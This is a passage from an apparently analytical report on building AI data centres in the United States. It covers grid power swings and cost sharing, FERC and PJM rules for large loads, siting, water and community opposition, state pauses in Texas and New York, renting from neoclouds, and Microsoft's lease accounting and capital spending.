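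The finding that time outweighs the price of power looks sound, but the finding that solar beats the grid is less certain. The study counts the whole rental price as lost, as if the chips were already sitting idle. If a GPU and its share of the server cost $35,000 and last five years, they cost about 80 cents an hour. A provider that has not bought them avoids that cost, so it loses at most $1.60 an hour. At the study's median location, solar and the grid break even when the loss is $1.61 an hour, so solar would then beat the grid in only about half of the country.

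The model also assumes that developers can get land without delay, although a solar plant of this size needs hundreds to thousands of acres and a gigawatt site would need nearly eight times as much. Some of the direct-current equipment is not yet on sale. The model estimates grid waits from queues for new power plants, because data on large loads are poor. But it leaves out the cost of grid upgrades, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is. The modelled sites also run at full power for only 99% of the year. The other 88 hours might be acceptable for training, but not to most cloud customers.

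### Power swings and sudden disconnections

During training, thousands of accelerators repeatedly calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Newkirk and colleagues report that the power draw of an eight-GPU server can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds. A site with 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 such servers, so a 2-kilowatt change in each would change the site's demand by 25 megawatts almost instantly. SPP lets large loads change their demand by no more than 20 megawatts a minute, and Alberta's grid operator allows only 10.

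The site has to smooth the swings in its own demand. Batteries and capacitors near the servers can supply short bursts of power, and software can stagger the work or keep chips busy during pauses, though keeping them busy wastes some power. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that running all the electricity for computing through equipment that converts it twice, which shields the supply from the swings, would add about 6% to the cost of energy. Sites that run only on their own generators need this smoothing even more, because a few turbines can't absorb a swing as easily as a large grid can.

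Data centres can also disturb the grid when they switch to backup power to protect their servers from a voltage dip. According to PJM (2026), a routine grid fault on 22 July 2026 led data centres in its region to move nearly 3.9 gigawatts from the grid to their own generators at once, the largest such transfer in its history. That was equivalent to almost two fifths of the load from the large computing sites PJM serves, which total about 10 gigawatts. The sudden excess of generation disturbed voltage and frequency across the eastern half of the continent, although PJM's operators kept control.

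PJM has asked FERC to approve rules that would require computing sites of 50 megawatts or more to stay connected to the grid during ordinary disturbances. New sites would have to prove that they comply before they connect, and existing ones would have at least a year from 16 January 2027. NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, sent FERC its own proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). A provider ordering backup equipment now should choose equipment with adjustable settings, because PJM is also working on limits to how fast demand may rise and fall.

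### Who pays for the upgrades

A developer usually pays for the line that serves only its own site. The cost of upgrades to the shared network is harder to assign. Under PJM's rules, a customer requesting new transmission service pays for upgrades that would not be needed without its request. But most data centres buy power through a local utility, which plans upgrades for its whole area and recovers the cost from all the customers there. For larger regional lines, PJM divides half the cost among all areas according to their demand, and the other half according to which areas use the line.

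Households can end up paying for transmission lines built mainly for data centres, even in other states. Buckeye, a group of Ohio electricity cooperatives, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth around Dominion's network in Virginia, largely from data centres, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. A study for Virginia's legislature estimated that data centres could raise a typical household's costs by as much as $37 a month. Effects so far are smaller. One analysis that Song and colleagues cite found that data centres raised US wholesale power prices by 2–6% on average between 2021 and 2025, and by more near the main clusters.

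Providers reply that a large, steady customer can lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Both sides can be right, depending on how much the grid upgrades for that customer cost. For example, a utility with fixed costs of $1 billion a year and a peak demand of 10 gigawatts must recover $100 a year for each kilowatt of demand. Adding a 1-gigawatt data centre that needs no upgrades cuts this charge to $91. If the data centre needs upgrades costing $200 million a year, the charge rises to $109 for everyone. The charge stays at $100 only if the upgrades cost $100 million a year, the same per gigawatt as the existing grid.

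Households fare worst when the utility builds the upgrades and the data centre never opens, because the other customers then owe $120 per kilowatt. Microsoft's pause in 2025 makes this a realistic risk, and this risk is the best argument for making large loads sign firm commitments. According to the law firm White & Case, FERC wants grid operators to adopt agreements under which large loads guarantee a minimum payment towards the network and back it with financial security. A provider that is confident of its demand loses little by signing, but one that wants to be able to slow down, as Amy Hood said Microsoft could, would have to pay for that option.

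PJM's auction to secure enough generation for the year starting in mid-2027 ended 6.6 gigawatts short of what it needs for reliability, according to FERC (2026). In January the governors of PJM's states asked that the cost of emergency purchases fall on utilities serving new data centres, unless those data centres had brought their own generation or agreed to accept power cuts. The Energy Department wants PJM to track whether each project opens, shrinks or is dropped, so that new generation costs can be charged to the customers responsible for them, according to a filing reported by Howland (2026) in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. Higher charges for data centres would protect households only from the costs that regulators can trace, because a shortage of power plants also raises the market price for everyone.

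### New rules for large loads

On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. The orders covered the application and study process, cost sharing, data centres built beside power plants, flexible connections and the study of power plants that serve nearby large loads. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders did not change any rules. They also did less than the Trump administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. The Energy Secretary had proposed standard national procedures, but FERC chose to let the regions differ. The main Texas grid is outside FERC's authority.

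PJM's initial proposal for new rules would have cut power first to large loads that did not bring matching new generation. On 9 October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). States regulate retail electricity, so a federal regulator has limited power to decide which of a utility's customers lose supply.

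The grid operators filed their next proposals on 16 November. PJM's proposal would study power plants and large loads together in a one-year process, require money and evidence of readiness earlier, and offer an interim service while utilities finish upgrades. It would also show states how much of the cost of new lines comes from data centres, so that states could charge the data centres for it. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generation, and clearer costs, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

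Writing for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that PJM's plan to study new power plants and customer connections together would slow both. The worry is reasonable, because a delay in one part of a combined study could hold up the rest. But studying a data centre with a nearby power plant can show that the pair needs fewer upgrades than either would alone. PJM's one-year target is a projection, and its members have not yet tested the process.

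PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. FERC has told the grid operators to avoid disrupting existing agreements and to allow time for those nearly complete. A provider close to signing therefore has good reason to finish under the current rules, unless one of the new flexible services would let its site start years earlier.

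## Finding sites and completing the buildings

A provider can use power only where it is allowed to build data centres and can cool them. Texas offered one of the shortest waits for power, about two and a half years in Dallas. But in August 2026 the state's governor ordered regulators to stop approving new data centre connections until they had audited the developers.

### What makes a site usable

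Older cloud data centres were mostly built near their users. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used a language model to search company reports, policy documents and news for the factors that attract AI data centres to a region. They found that new sites cluster in places that combine power, fibre, a cool climate and favourable policy. The study expects fewer than ten regions to account for nearly two thirds of the electricity used by six large companies' data centres in 2030. Amazon spreads its sites most widely, Microsoft and Oracle tend to follow tax incentives and regulation, and Google looks for renewable power and good networks. Because the study relies on the reasons that companies and reporters write down, it may understate the role of tax breaks if companies prefer to talk about renewable power.

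Land for a large campus has to be flat, outside flood plains and open to industrial use. The site also needs at least two separate fibre routes, so that it stays connected if digging work cuts one of them.

How much a site's distance matters depends on the work. Light covers about 200 kilometres of fibre in a millisecond, so a site 1,000 kilometres away adds 10 milliseconds to every round trip. Someone who waits five seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice the delay, but a program that sends 200 database requests, one after another, takes two seconds longer. Some customers must also keep their data in a particular country, which rules out cheaper sites abroad.

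Strength in one of these areas rarely makes up for failure in another. For example, cheap land doesn't help a site without water. A planner should start with the problems that would take longest to fix. A new fibre route may take about a year, while a water plant or grid connection can take six or seven years. If a county refuses permission, the provider may have to build elsewhere.

### From permit to handover

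The local government decides whether the land can be used for a data centre. State regulators usually issue the environmental permits, including those for exhaust from backup generators. Builders then prepare the ground, pour foundations and put up the walls and roof. Mechanical contractors install chillers, pumps and pipes, while electricians install transformers, switchgear, batteries, generators and cable.

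Before handover, engineers test each system and then the whole building. They use load banks, which are large heaters that draw as much power as the servers will, and cut the grid supply to see whether the batteries and generators take over. One missing switchboard can delay the whole-building test.

Electricians and pipefitters are more likely than concrete crews to delay a data centre's opening. Their work comes late, depends on equipment with long lead times and has grown as AI servers have moved to liquid cooling. A remote campus may also need thousands of workers from elsewhere, and housing for them. Providers can save time by having factories assemble whole electrical rooms and by opening a campus one hall at a time.

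A permit can take years if nobody has applied for it before. In Minnesota, large sites need a state commission's approval for their backup generators. The first applicants might wait two years while the commission settles new questions, according to the Star Tribune's *As huge data centers spread across country, developers are halting projects*. Some developers are waiting for someone else to apply first. In July 2025, a Georgia agency told regional planners to pause one type of review because so many proposals had arrived (AJC, 2025).

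Announced opening dates are a poor guide to supply. Early in 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate compared the dates announced for large data centres with evidence of building work. It found that about 16 gigawatts were due to open that year, but only about 5 were under construction. Construction typically takes 18 to 36 months, so most of the other 11 gigawatts could not have opened on time. The count gives projects from developers with no customers the same weight as Microsoft's, so it is better evidence of how reliable announcements are than of how often builders finish late.

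### What faster work is worth

Microsoft opened 88 data centres in the year to June 2026, 31 of them in the last quarter. It also added a gigawatt of capacity that quarter, or about 32 megawatts per new data centre if all of it was in the new buildings. Much of the new supply therefore seems to come from buildings of fairly ordinary size, or from the first halls of larger ones.

When the Fairwater site in Wisconsin opened six weeks early, Microsoft said it could recognise revenue sooner. If a gigawatt earns $10 billion a year, as in the earlier example, six weeks of revenue is about $1.15 billion per gigawatt, or $115 million for a 100-megawatt hall. The six weeks are relative to Microsoft's own schedule, so they don't show whether construction was fast by industry standards.

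Faster installation has a similar effect. By April 2026 Microsoft had cut the time from a GPU's arrival to its first use by nearly 20% since the start of the year, and by July the cut over the whole financial year was nearly 50%. It did not give the times in days. Microsoft was buying about $27 billion of short-lived equipment a quarter. If the wait fell from eight weeks to four, for example, roughly $8 billion of hardware would be earning money at any given moment instead of waiting to be installed.

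Neither improvement requires more chips or power lines, so both are unusually cheap ways to add capacity. But each can be made only once, and halving a four-week wait again would save only two weeks.

### Water on the hottest day

Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, and they need far more of it in a heatwave than in winter. A water utility has to size its treatment plant, pumps and pipes for the busiest day. Engineers describe the problem with a peaking factor:

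peaking factor = water used on the busiest day ÷ water used on an average day

*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) puts the ratio of peak to average daily water use at 1.5 to 2.5 for most users of public water, and at 3 to more than 30 for data centres. One Microsoft site in Wisconsin asked for a peak of 2.6 million litres a day, about 30 times its average use of 87,000 litres. Even when the reservoir is full, the treatment plant can clean only a limited amount of water each day.

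The paper, published in June, describes three places where delivery capacity limited a project:

- **Newton County, Georgia.** A data centre asked for 22.7 million litres a day, more than the county had to spare, and the project did not go ahead. Water rates there were already due to rise 33% over two years as the utility paid for upgrades.
- **Lebanon, Indiana.** A Meta campus will need 30.3 million litres a day when complete, even though it cools its servers with a closed loop of liquid. The city can't supply the full amount until 2031, six years after construction began.
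- **Port Washington, Wisconsin.** A request for 4.5 million litres a day led to an upgrade costing more than $100 million, in a city with less than 7.6 million litres a day of capacity left.

The paper uses these cases because water was a problem there, so they don't show how common such problems are. Across ten American sites, it estimates that evaporative cooling would take between 0.2% and 134% of the local utility's peak capacity. Nationally, data centres would account for only about 1% of public water withdrawals in 2030.

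A large provider can also afford the upgrades. Port Washington's costs less than 1% of the $12.5 billion used earlier as the price of a one-gigawatt shell. The six years in Lebanon are harder to manage. Some analysts the paper cites think water is replacing power as the binding constraint on where to build. That may be true in Phoenix, where the paper finds that data centres would already take more water than a drought-stricken river system can sustain, but it is less convincing as a general claim because a provider can usually avoid most of the water use.

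Dry cooling blows air over radiators instead of evaporating water, but it uses more electricity. Evaporation cuts the power needed for cooling on summer peaks by 25–35%. Suppose the earlier site, with 1 gigawatt of power and 400,000 accelerators, uses 150 of its 200 megawatts of overhead for cooling. If evaporation was saving 30%, switching to dry cooling would leave enough power for only about 376,000 accelerators on the hottest days. Southern Nevada has banned evaporative cooling in new developments, so providers building there have to accept that loss.

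A hybrid cooling system evaporates water only in hot weather, so it reduces annual water use more than peak use. AWS uses recycled waste water at 24 locations, which spares the drinking water supply. A site can also store water, but covering a shortfall of 3 million litres a day during a ten-day heatwave would need a tank as large as 12 Olympic swimming pools. Before buying land, a planner should ask the utility how much water it can deliver on its worst summer day, and in which year it can do so.

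### When a community refuses

Developers also need public consent, and they can lose it as they build more. Each new project adds noise, traffic or power lines to a place that may have tolerated the earlier ones. Industrial Info reports polls from mid-2026 in which as many as seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their community, nearly double the share a year earlier.

Large providers have already lost sites because residents objected. Google withdrew a plan to build on farmland in Indianapolis in September 2025, and Microsoft dropped a plan for a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, the next month. Using press reports, public records and project announcements, the energy news company Heatmap counted at least 25 American projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition. Together they would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts, more than the 3.9 gigawatts that AWS added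 that year, but some might have failed anyway for lack of power or customers.

Local governments have also begun to stop applications altogether. In June 2026 San Marcos became the first Texas city to impose a moratorium, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, DCD reported. Loudoun has more data centres than almost any other county in the world and collects substantial tax revenue from them, so its vote suggests that such revenue doesn't guarantee continued approval.

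Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium on large data centres. Its legislature voted to halt projects of 20 megawatts or more until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*.

Residents most often object to higher bills, water use and noise. King (2026) reported in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* that Kathy Hochul, New York's governor, gave those three reasons for her order. People also resent tax breaks and secrecy. Akinade and colleagues note that operators have treated water figures as trade secrets, and that the group Milwaukee Riverkeeper went to court over Microsoft's water use in Racine County, Wisconsin.

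Developers reply that they bring construction work and tax revenue, and that newer cooling systems use little water. New York business groups warned that Hochul's pause could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). In January 2026 Microsoft promised to cover the full cost of its power, replace more water than it uses and not ask for local property tax cuts.

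Promises like Microsoft's address the complaints about money fairly well if regulators can enforce them, but they do less for people who will hear the fans at night. The argument about jobs is weaker than it first appears, because a finished data centre employs far fewer people than its construction did.

### What the governors ordered

The governors of Texas and New York have issued orders that are narrower than a pause on new server campuses, which is what 李 said in September they had demanded.

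| | New York, 14 July 2026 | Texas, 3 August 2026 | Texas, 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | State environmental permits | Approval of new grid connections | State environmental permits |
| Projects covered | New or expanded data centres able to use 50 MW or more | Data centres in the main Texas grid's connection process | Data centres seeking new permits |
| Main gaps | Local permits; state applications already complete; research, education, medical and manufacturing sites | Operating sites; areas outside the main grid, such as El Paso; sites with their own power | Permits already issued |
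| Duration | Up to one year | Until the audit ends | Until the power and water audits end |

Governor Hochul's Executive Order 62 gives New York time to write rules on the environment, electricity bills and payments to communities. According to MeriTalk, developers can still get local approval and prepare projects, but can't finish the state's part of the process.

New York's grid operator had nearly 12 gigawatts of data centre requests in May, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The order halted $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Shells alone cost $12.5 billion a gigawatt, so $10 billion would pay for less than one gigawatt, and most of the requests were probably far from construction.

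In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told Texas's utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, to audit every data centre seeking a connection before any more could move forward. Developers must disclose their owners, tax breaks, power and water use, and measures against noise and traffic. ERCOT will refuse to connect any project that doesn't comply, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). ERCOT had connection requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record peak demand, and about 90% came from data centres.

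The governor's office described the directive as a pause on all pending connection requests, according to the law firm Seyfarth. *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, advised clients that it was "not a moratorium on data center development". Both descriptions are defensible, since a developer could keep building but could not get a new approval to connect.

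ERCOT first expected to audit 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centres (Washington Examiner, *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’*). By September it planned to survey more than 400 (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). It had decided to include projects of 25 to 75 megawatts as well as the larger ones in its current group study, which may explain the increase.

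The audit's short-term effect on capacity was probably small. Only 6 large projects were due for ERCOT's August stability check, which comes shortly before a site can draw power, and at most 17 more were eligible for the one in November. ERCOT asked to keep these projects in the checks during the audit. As of August, it had not moved its April 2027 deadline for the group study.

The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is up to about $300 million a gigawatt, or 11 days of revenue in the earlier example. If all those sites were ready to open, a delay of several months would cost far more.

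In September, Abbott told Texas's environmental regulator to issue no permits to data centres until ERCOT and the state water board had finished their audits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). This partly closed a gap in the August order, because a site with its own gas turbines didn't need ERCOT's approval but did need an air permit.

The regulator was reviewing data centre permits again by 18 November, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026). But an environmental permit doesn't give a project a grid connection, and ERCOT had been aiming to finish its own audit in December. Rains calls Abbott the outgoing governor, so his successor could change the policy again.

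Chen and colleagues had rated Texas among the places best able to absorb new data centres, because the centres would use a small share of the state's power system. They compared electricity demand with generating capacity and did not consider voters. A provider with five planned sites can limit the damage from any one state's political decision by spreading them across states. Suppose each state has a 10% chance of a pause. If all five sites are in one state, the provider has a 10% chance of losing all of them for a time. If they are in five states that decide independently, the chance of losing at least one rises to 41%, but the chance of losing all five falls to 1 in 100,000.

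### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or flood should affect only one. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates. An attacker can choose to hit two zones on the same night, so the risk of losing both in a war can't be estimated by treating their outages as independent. If outages were independent and each zone had a 1% chance of a long one in a year, the chance of two particular zones both failing in the same year would be 1 in 10,000.

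Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. That was easiest for those who already kept copies of their data elsewhere. The others needed available machines in another region, which are hard to find in a shortage, and the law may have required some of them to keep their data in the country.

The Gulf still attracts developers because it has cheap energy, available land and governments that want AI data centres. The attacks may not put them off, because a rough estimate suggests that savings on power could exceed the expected losses. A gigawatt site with $35 billion of Nvidia equipment in a $12.5 billion shell is worth about $47.5 billion. If it has a 1% chance each year of an attack that destroys a tenth of it, the expected loss is under $50 million a year. If the site uses 7 terawatt-hours a year, as in the earlier example, power that costs $50 less per megawatt-hour saves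 it $350 million a year.

The comparison leaves out lost revenue and customers who don't come back, and the 1% is a guess that could be badly wrong if there is a war. Insurance may not help, because property policies commonly exclude war. Even a provider with the money to rebuild would have to order new accelerators and memory from suppliers that have already sold most of their output.

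## Renting and financing capacity

A provider that can't build data centres fast enough can lease a building and install its own chips, or rent accelerators that another company has installed. Microsoft does both. It has also turned to AWS, its largest rival, for extra capacity to run GitHub, its code-hosting service (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*).

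### Own, lease or rent

| | Own the site | Lease a powered shell | Rent installed accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.5 years in Dallas and 7 in Virginia, from planning to grid connection | Months if the building is finished, as slow as owning if it is not | Days or weeks if machines are free, nine months or more if the neocloud has to build |
| Cost | Usually lowest over the building's life | Adds the landlord's profit and borrowing costs | Adds the neocloud's profit on the chips as well |
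| Control | Choice of design, chips and schedule | Choice of chips, within the building's power and cooling | The neocloud buys, installs and maintains the machines |
| Exit | Construction can stop in weeks, but a finished site is hard to sell in a slump | Ties the provider in for up to 20 years | Ends with the contract, often after about five years |

One of Microsoft's contracts gives a rough idea of what renting costs. In November 2025 IREN, an Australian company that began as a bitcoin miner, agreed to rent Microsoft accelerators in Childress, Texas, for $9.7 billion over five years, or $1.94 billion a year. IREN said it would buy the machines from Dell for about $5.8 billion and that they would draw about 200 megawatts.

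If Microsoft had bought the same equipment and written it off over five years, the equipment would have cost $1.16 billion a year. At the earlier ratio of 1.25, the site would draw 250 megawatts. A shell of that size would cost about $3.1 billion, or $0.12 billion a year over 25 years. Grid power at 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour would add $0.10 billion a year if the site ran at 80% load, as in the earlier example. Interest at 5% on an average of $6 billion would add $0.30 billion. In total, owning would cost about $1.68 billion a year before staff and upkeep, and renting costs about 15% more than that.

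The extra cost of renting is small compared with the cost of waiting. At the $10 billion a gigawatt used earlier, the site would bring in $2.5 billion of revenue a year, leaving a profit of $0.56 billion if Microsoft rents and $0.82 billion if it owns. Over five years, Microsoft would make $2.8 billion by renting, and less by owning if its own site opened more than about 19 months after the rented one. Even in Dallas, the delay would probably be longer than that. The calculation ignores the value of owning a building that lasts another 20 years.

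Rented capacity is also easier for a provider to give up than capacity it owns. Microsoft let a contract for AI computing from Oracle lapse, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). People familiar with the matter said the older Nvidia chips no longer met Microsoft's specifications. If Microsoft had owned the chips, it would have had to find another use for them or sell them.

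Oracle may not have lost much. It said in September that other customers were renewing contracts for four-year-old GPUs at 20% above the original price. A short contract lets the customer leave but also allows the supplier to raise the price in a shortage.

### Microsoft's late suppliers

Microsoft has rented computing capacity from IREN, Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and CoreWeave because it couldn't build fast enough. The Nebius contract, for a site in New Jersey, is worth $17.4 billion. At signing, Nebius said it would pay for the equipment partly by borrowing against the contract, and that Microsoft's creditworthiness would help it borrow on better terms. Microsoft can cancel part of the order if Nebius misses a delivery date and can't offer substitute capacity.

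Late deliveries of some of this capacity held Microsoft's spending in the third quarter of 2026 to $45.2 billion, against a forecast of more than $50 billion. So much spending could move at once because Microsoft counts the full principal of a finance lease, which accountants treat much like a purchase, on the day the lease begins, as Amy Hood explained in Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

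For example, if Microsoft treats the whole IREN contract as a finance lease and IREN delivers it in four equal parts, each part would cost $485 million a year for five years, with a present value of about $2.1 billion at 5% interest. Two late deliveries would remove $4.2 billion from one quarter's capital expenditure, although Microsoft would have paid only a small part of that in cash during the quarter.

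Microsoft did not name the late suppliers, but two accounts point to IREN. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 summarised reporting by The Information and Bloomberg in *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*, which says that people familiar with the matter identified IREN as one of the late suppliers. It adds that rising loan costs were putting pressure on IREN, and that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the shortfall IREN caused.

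ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian account of Business Insider's reporting, describes the research firm Aterio's analysis of satellite images. On 21 October the last of IREN's four buildings for Microsoft still had no backup generators or cooling equipment. An equipment shortage had also delayed the first building, which Microsoft accepted in August, nine months after signing the contract.

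The same analysis found that about 140 megawatts of the Nebius project could slip into 2027. DataOne, the developer building the site for Nebius, had trouble getting permits for its generators and then for the fuel cells it chose instead. In September regulators fined it $1 million for running generators without permits. At $10 billion a gigawatt a year, 140 megawatts would earn about $117 million a month, so the delay would cost far more than the fine.

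The late deliveries are making Microsoft's next few quarters harder. Hood said that some GPU contracts had moved to the first half of 2027, and that Microsoft still needed further efficiency gains to reach its forecast of 49–50% growth for Azure in the fourth quarter. According to 信報, it was the third time she had raised such delays on a call. Some senior executives felt "buyer's remorse", and the company was debating whether to sign any more neocloud contracts.

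Microsoft has dropped out as the main customer of Nscale's data centre in Essex, England, where the grid connection was late, according to *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026). It also declined an option in Texas that would have more than doubled an existing deal and could have brought Nscale tens of billions of dollars, according to *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (ServerNews, 2026).

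### How CoreWeave's delay spread

In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for that year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion because a developer was late with a data centre. It also cut its planned capital expenditure from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion. Its shares fell 16% the next day.

The Wall Street Journal later traced much of the problem to Denton, Texas, where Core Scientific was preparing a site that CoreWeave would equip for OpenAI. Heavy rain and wind had stopped work there for about two months. CoreWeave couldn't install its chips for OpenAI until Core Scientific finished the halls.

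CoreWeave said that the affected customer had agreed to later start and end dates, so the contract kept its full value. But CoreWeave would be paid later than planned. A neocloud owes interest on the money it borrows to buy equipment, even if the building is not ready. If it has borrowed $5 billion at 10%, each month of delay costs about $42 million in interest.

Shareholders filed a class action against CoreWeave in January 2026, alleging that it overstated its ability to meet demand and played down the risk of relying on outside developers. Law firms often sue after a share price falls sharply, so the suit does not prove that CoreWeave misled anyone. The delay made OpenAI wait for computing capacity, but it caused a direct financial loss for investors who had bought CoreWeave shares expecting prompt delivery.

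A neocloud's delivery date is only as reliable as its developer's. Before signing, a customer should find out who owns the building, whether the owner has its permits and who pays if the building is late.

### Spending, cash flow and debt

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it pays for property and equipment. A company with negative free cash flow has to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building.

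Amazon (2026) reported that its free cash flow for the year to September was −$42.4 billion, against $14.8 billion a year earlier. Its operations brought in $168.3 billion, about 80% of the $210.7 billion it spent. Free cash flow has also turned negative at Google's parent, Alphabet, and at Meta, and both have sold new shares to raise money, according to *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) by the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇. The table's capital expenditure figures for Alphabet and Meta come from Fortune's October 2026 count of spending plans.

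| Company | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Bonds and loans, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion planned for 2026 | −$42.4 billion, year to September 2026 | About $66 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion planned for 2026 | $18.6 billion, third quarter of 2026 | About $40 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion planned for 2026 | Negative | About $47 billion |
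| Meta | Up to $145 billion planned for 2026 | Negative | About $59 billion |
| Oracle | About $50 billion planned for the year to May 2026 | About −$13 billion, year to November 2025 | About $108 billion |

The debt figures are a year old and understate current debt. Oracle, for instance, said in February 2026 that it would raise $45–50 billion that year by issuing debt and shares. The capital expenditure column also mixes definitions, because Microsoft counts a finance lease in full when it starts, while Meta counts the repayments as it makes them.

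Oracle is in a much weaker position than the others. Before the AI boom it was a software company with modest capital needs, and it now owes more than Amazon while earning far less. Microsoft is in the strongest position. It expects to keep its free cash flow positive until at least June 2027, but Hood said it would also use outside funding when the terms were attractive.

The table leaves out most of what these companies have promised to pay in future. A provider that rents a building under an operating lease doesn't treat it as a purchase, so the lease never appears in capital expenditure. A lease that hasn't begun isn't on the balance sheet either, even if the provider can't cancel it, and appears only in the notes to the accounts. Oracle had $248 billion of such leases at the end of November 2025, more than twice its debt at the time. The Next Web reported that Bloomberg's October 2026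 count put the five companies' future spending commitments at more than $3 trillion, including some unrelated to AI.

A company can also set up a separate business to borrow on its behalf. In October 2025 Meta and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint venture to build a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The funds' side of the venture sold bonds to pay for construction, and Meta will rent the finished buildings on a first lease of only four years, with options to extend.

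Investors would be unlikely to lend for a giant data centre backed only by a four-year lease, so Meta also guaranteed part of the buildings' value for the first 16 years. If it leaves and the buildings are then worth less than the guaranteed amount, it has to pay up to a set limit. The arrangement gives Meta some flexibility and relieves it of some risk. But Meta could face a large bill in a slump, when it is most likely to leave and the buildings are likely to be worth least.

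### When a building lasts 25 years instead of 15

In July 2026, Microsoft lengthened the useful life it assumes for its buildings, which cut $15 billion from its planned spending for the year because of how American accounting rules classify leases.

A lease counts as a finance lease if it meets any one of five tests. Two of them matter most for a data centre:

- The lease covers most of the building's remaining life, which companies usually take to mean 75% or more.
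- The rent, at today's value, amounts to nearly all of what the building is worth, usually 90% or more.

Suppose Microsoft rents a new building worth $1.3 billion for 15 years at $100 million a year. At 5% interest, the rent is worth about $1.04 billion today, or 80% of the building's value, so the lease doesn't meet the second test. If the building lasts 15 years, the lease covers its whole life. It is then a finance lease, and Microsoft adds $1.04 billion to its capital expenditure when it moves in. If the building lasts 25 years, the lease covers only 60% of its life, so it is an operating lease and adds nothing to capital expenditure.

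In both cases, Microsoft pays the same rent to the same landlord and records the lease as a liability on its balance sheet when the lease begins. Only the capital expenditure figure falls. If every affected lease were like this one, a $15 billion fall in that figure would represent about $1.4 billion of rent a year.

The change to operating leases makes Microsoft's spending look smaller but will gradually make its free cash flow look worse. With a finance lease, about $52 million of the first year's $100 million in payments would be interest, which reduces operating cash flow. The other $48 million would repay principal, which companies record as financing, so it would not reduce free cash flow. With an operating lease, the full $100 million would reduce free cash flow. Microsoft had already said in July that higher operating lease payments were holding back its cash flow.

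The change also spreads the cost of buildings that Microsoft owns over more years. A $12.5 billion shell costs $833 million a year over 15 years, or $500 million a year over 25. Microsoft expected little effect on its operating profit in the year to June 2027.

An estimate of 25 years seems reasonable for a building, since Amazon expects its own buildings to last 30 or more. Investors should still add the $15 billion back when they compare Microsoft's 2026 spending with earlier years. They should also watch how fast Microsoft's operating leases grow, because capital expenditure will now exclude much of its expansion.

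The life of the chips matters far more to profits. Writing off a gigawatt's Nvidia equipment over four years instead of six would raise the yearly cost from $5.8 billion to $8.75 billion. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming that chips last longer than they do.

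Oracle's renewals at higher prices are evidence against Burry's argument, at least while chips are scarce, and Microsoft's decision not to renew is weak evidence for it. Providers can rent out a four-year-old chip at a good price when customers can't get new ones, but for much less once they can. The accounts will therefore be most reliable if the shortage lasts. If it ends, providers may have to write off many chips early.

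### The customers behind the backlog

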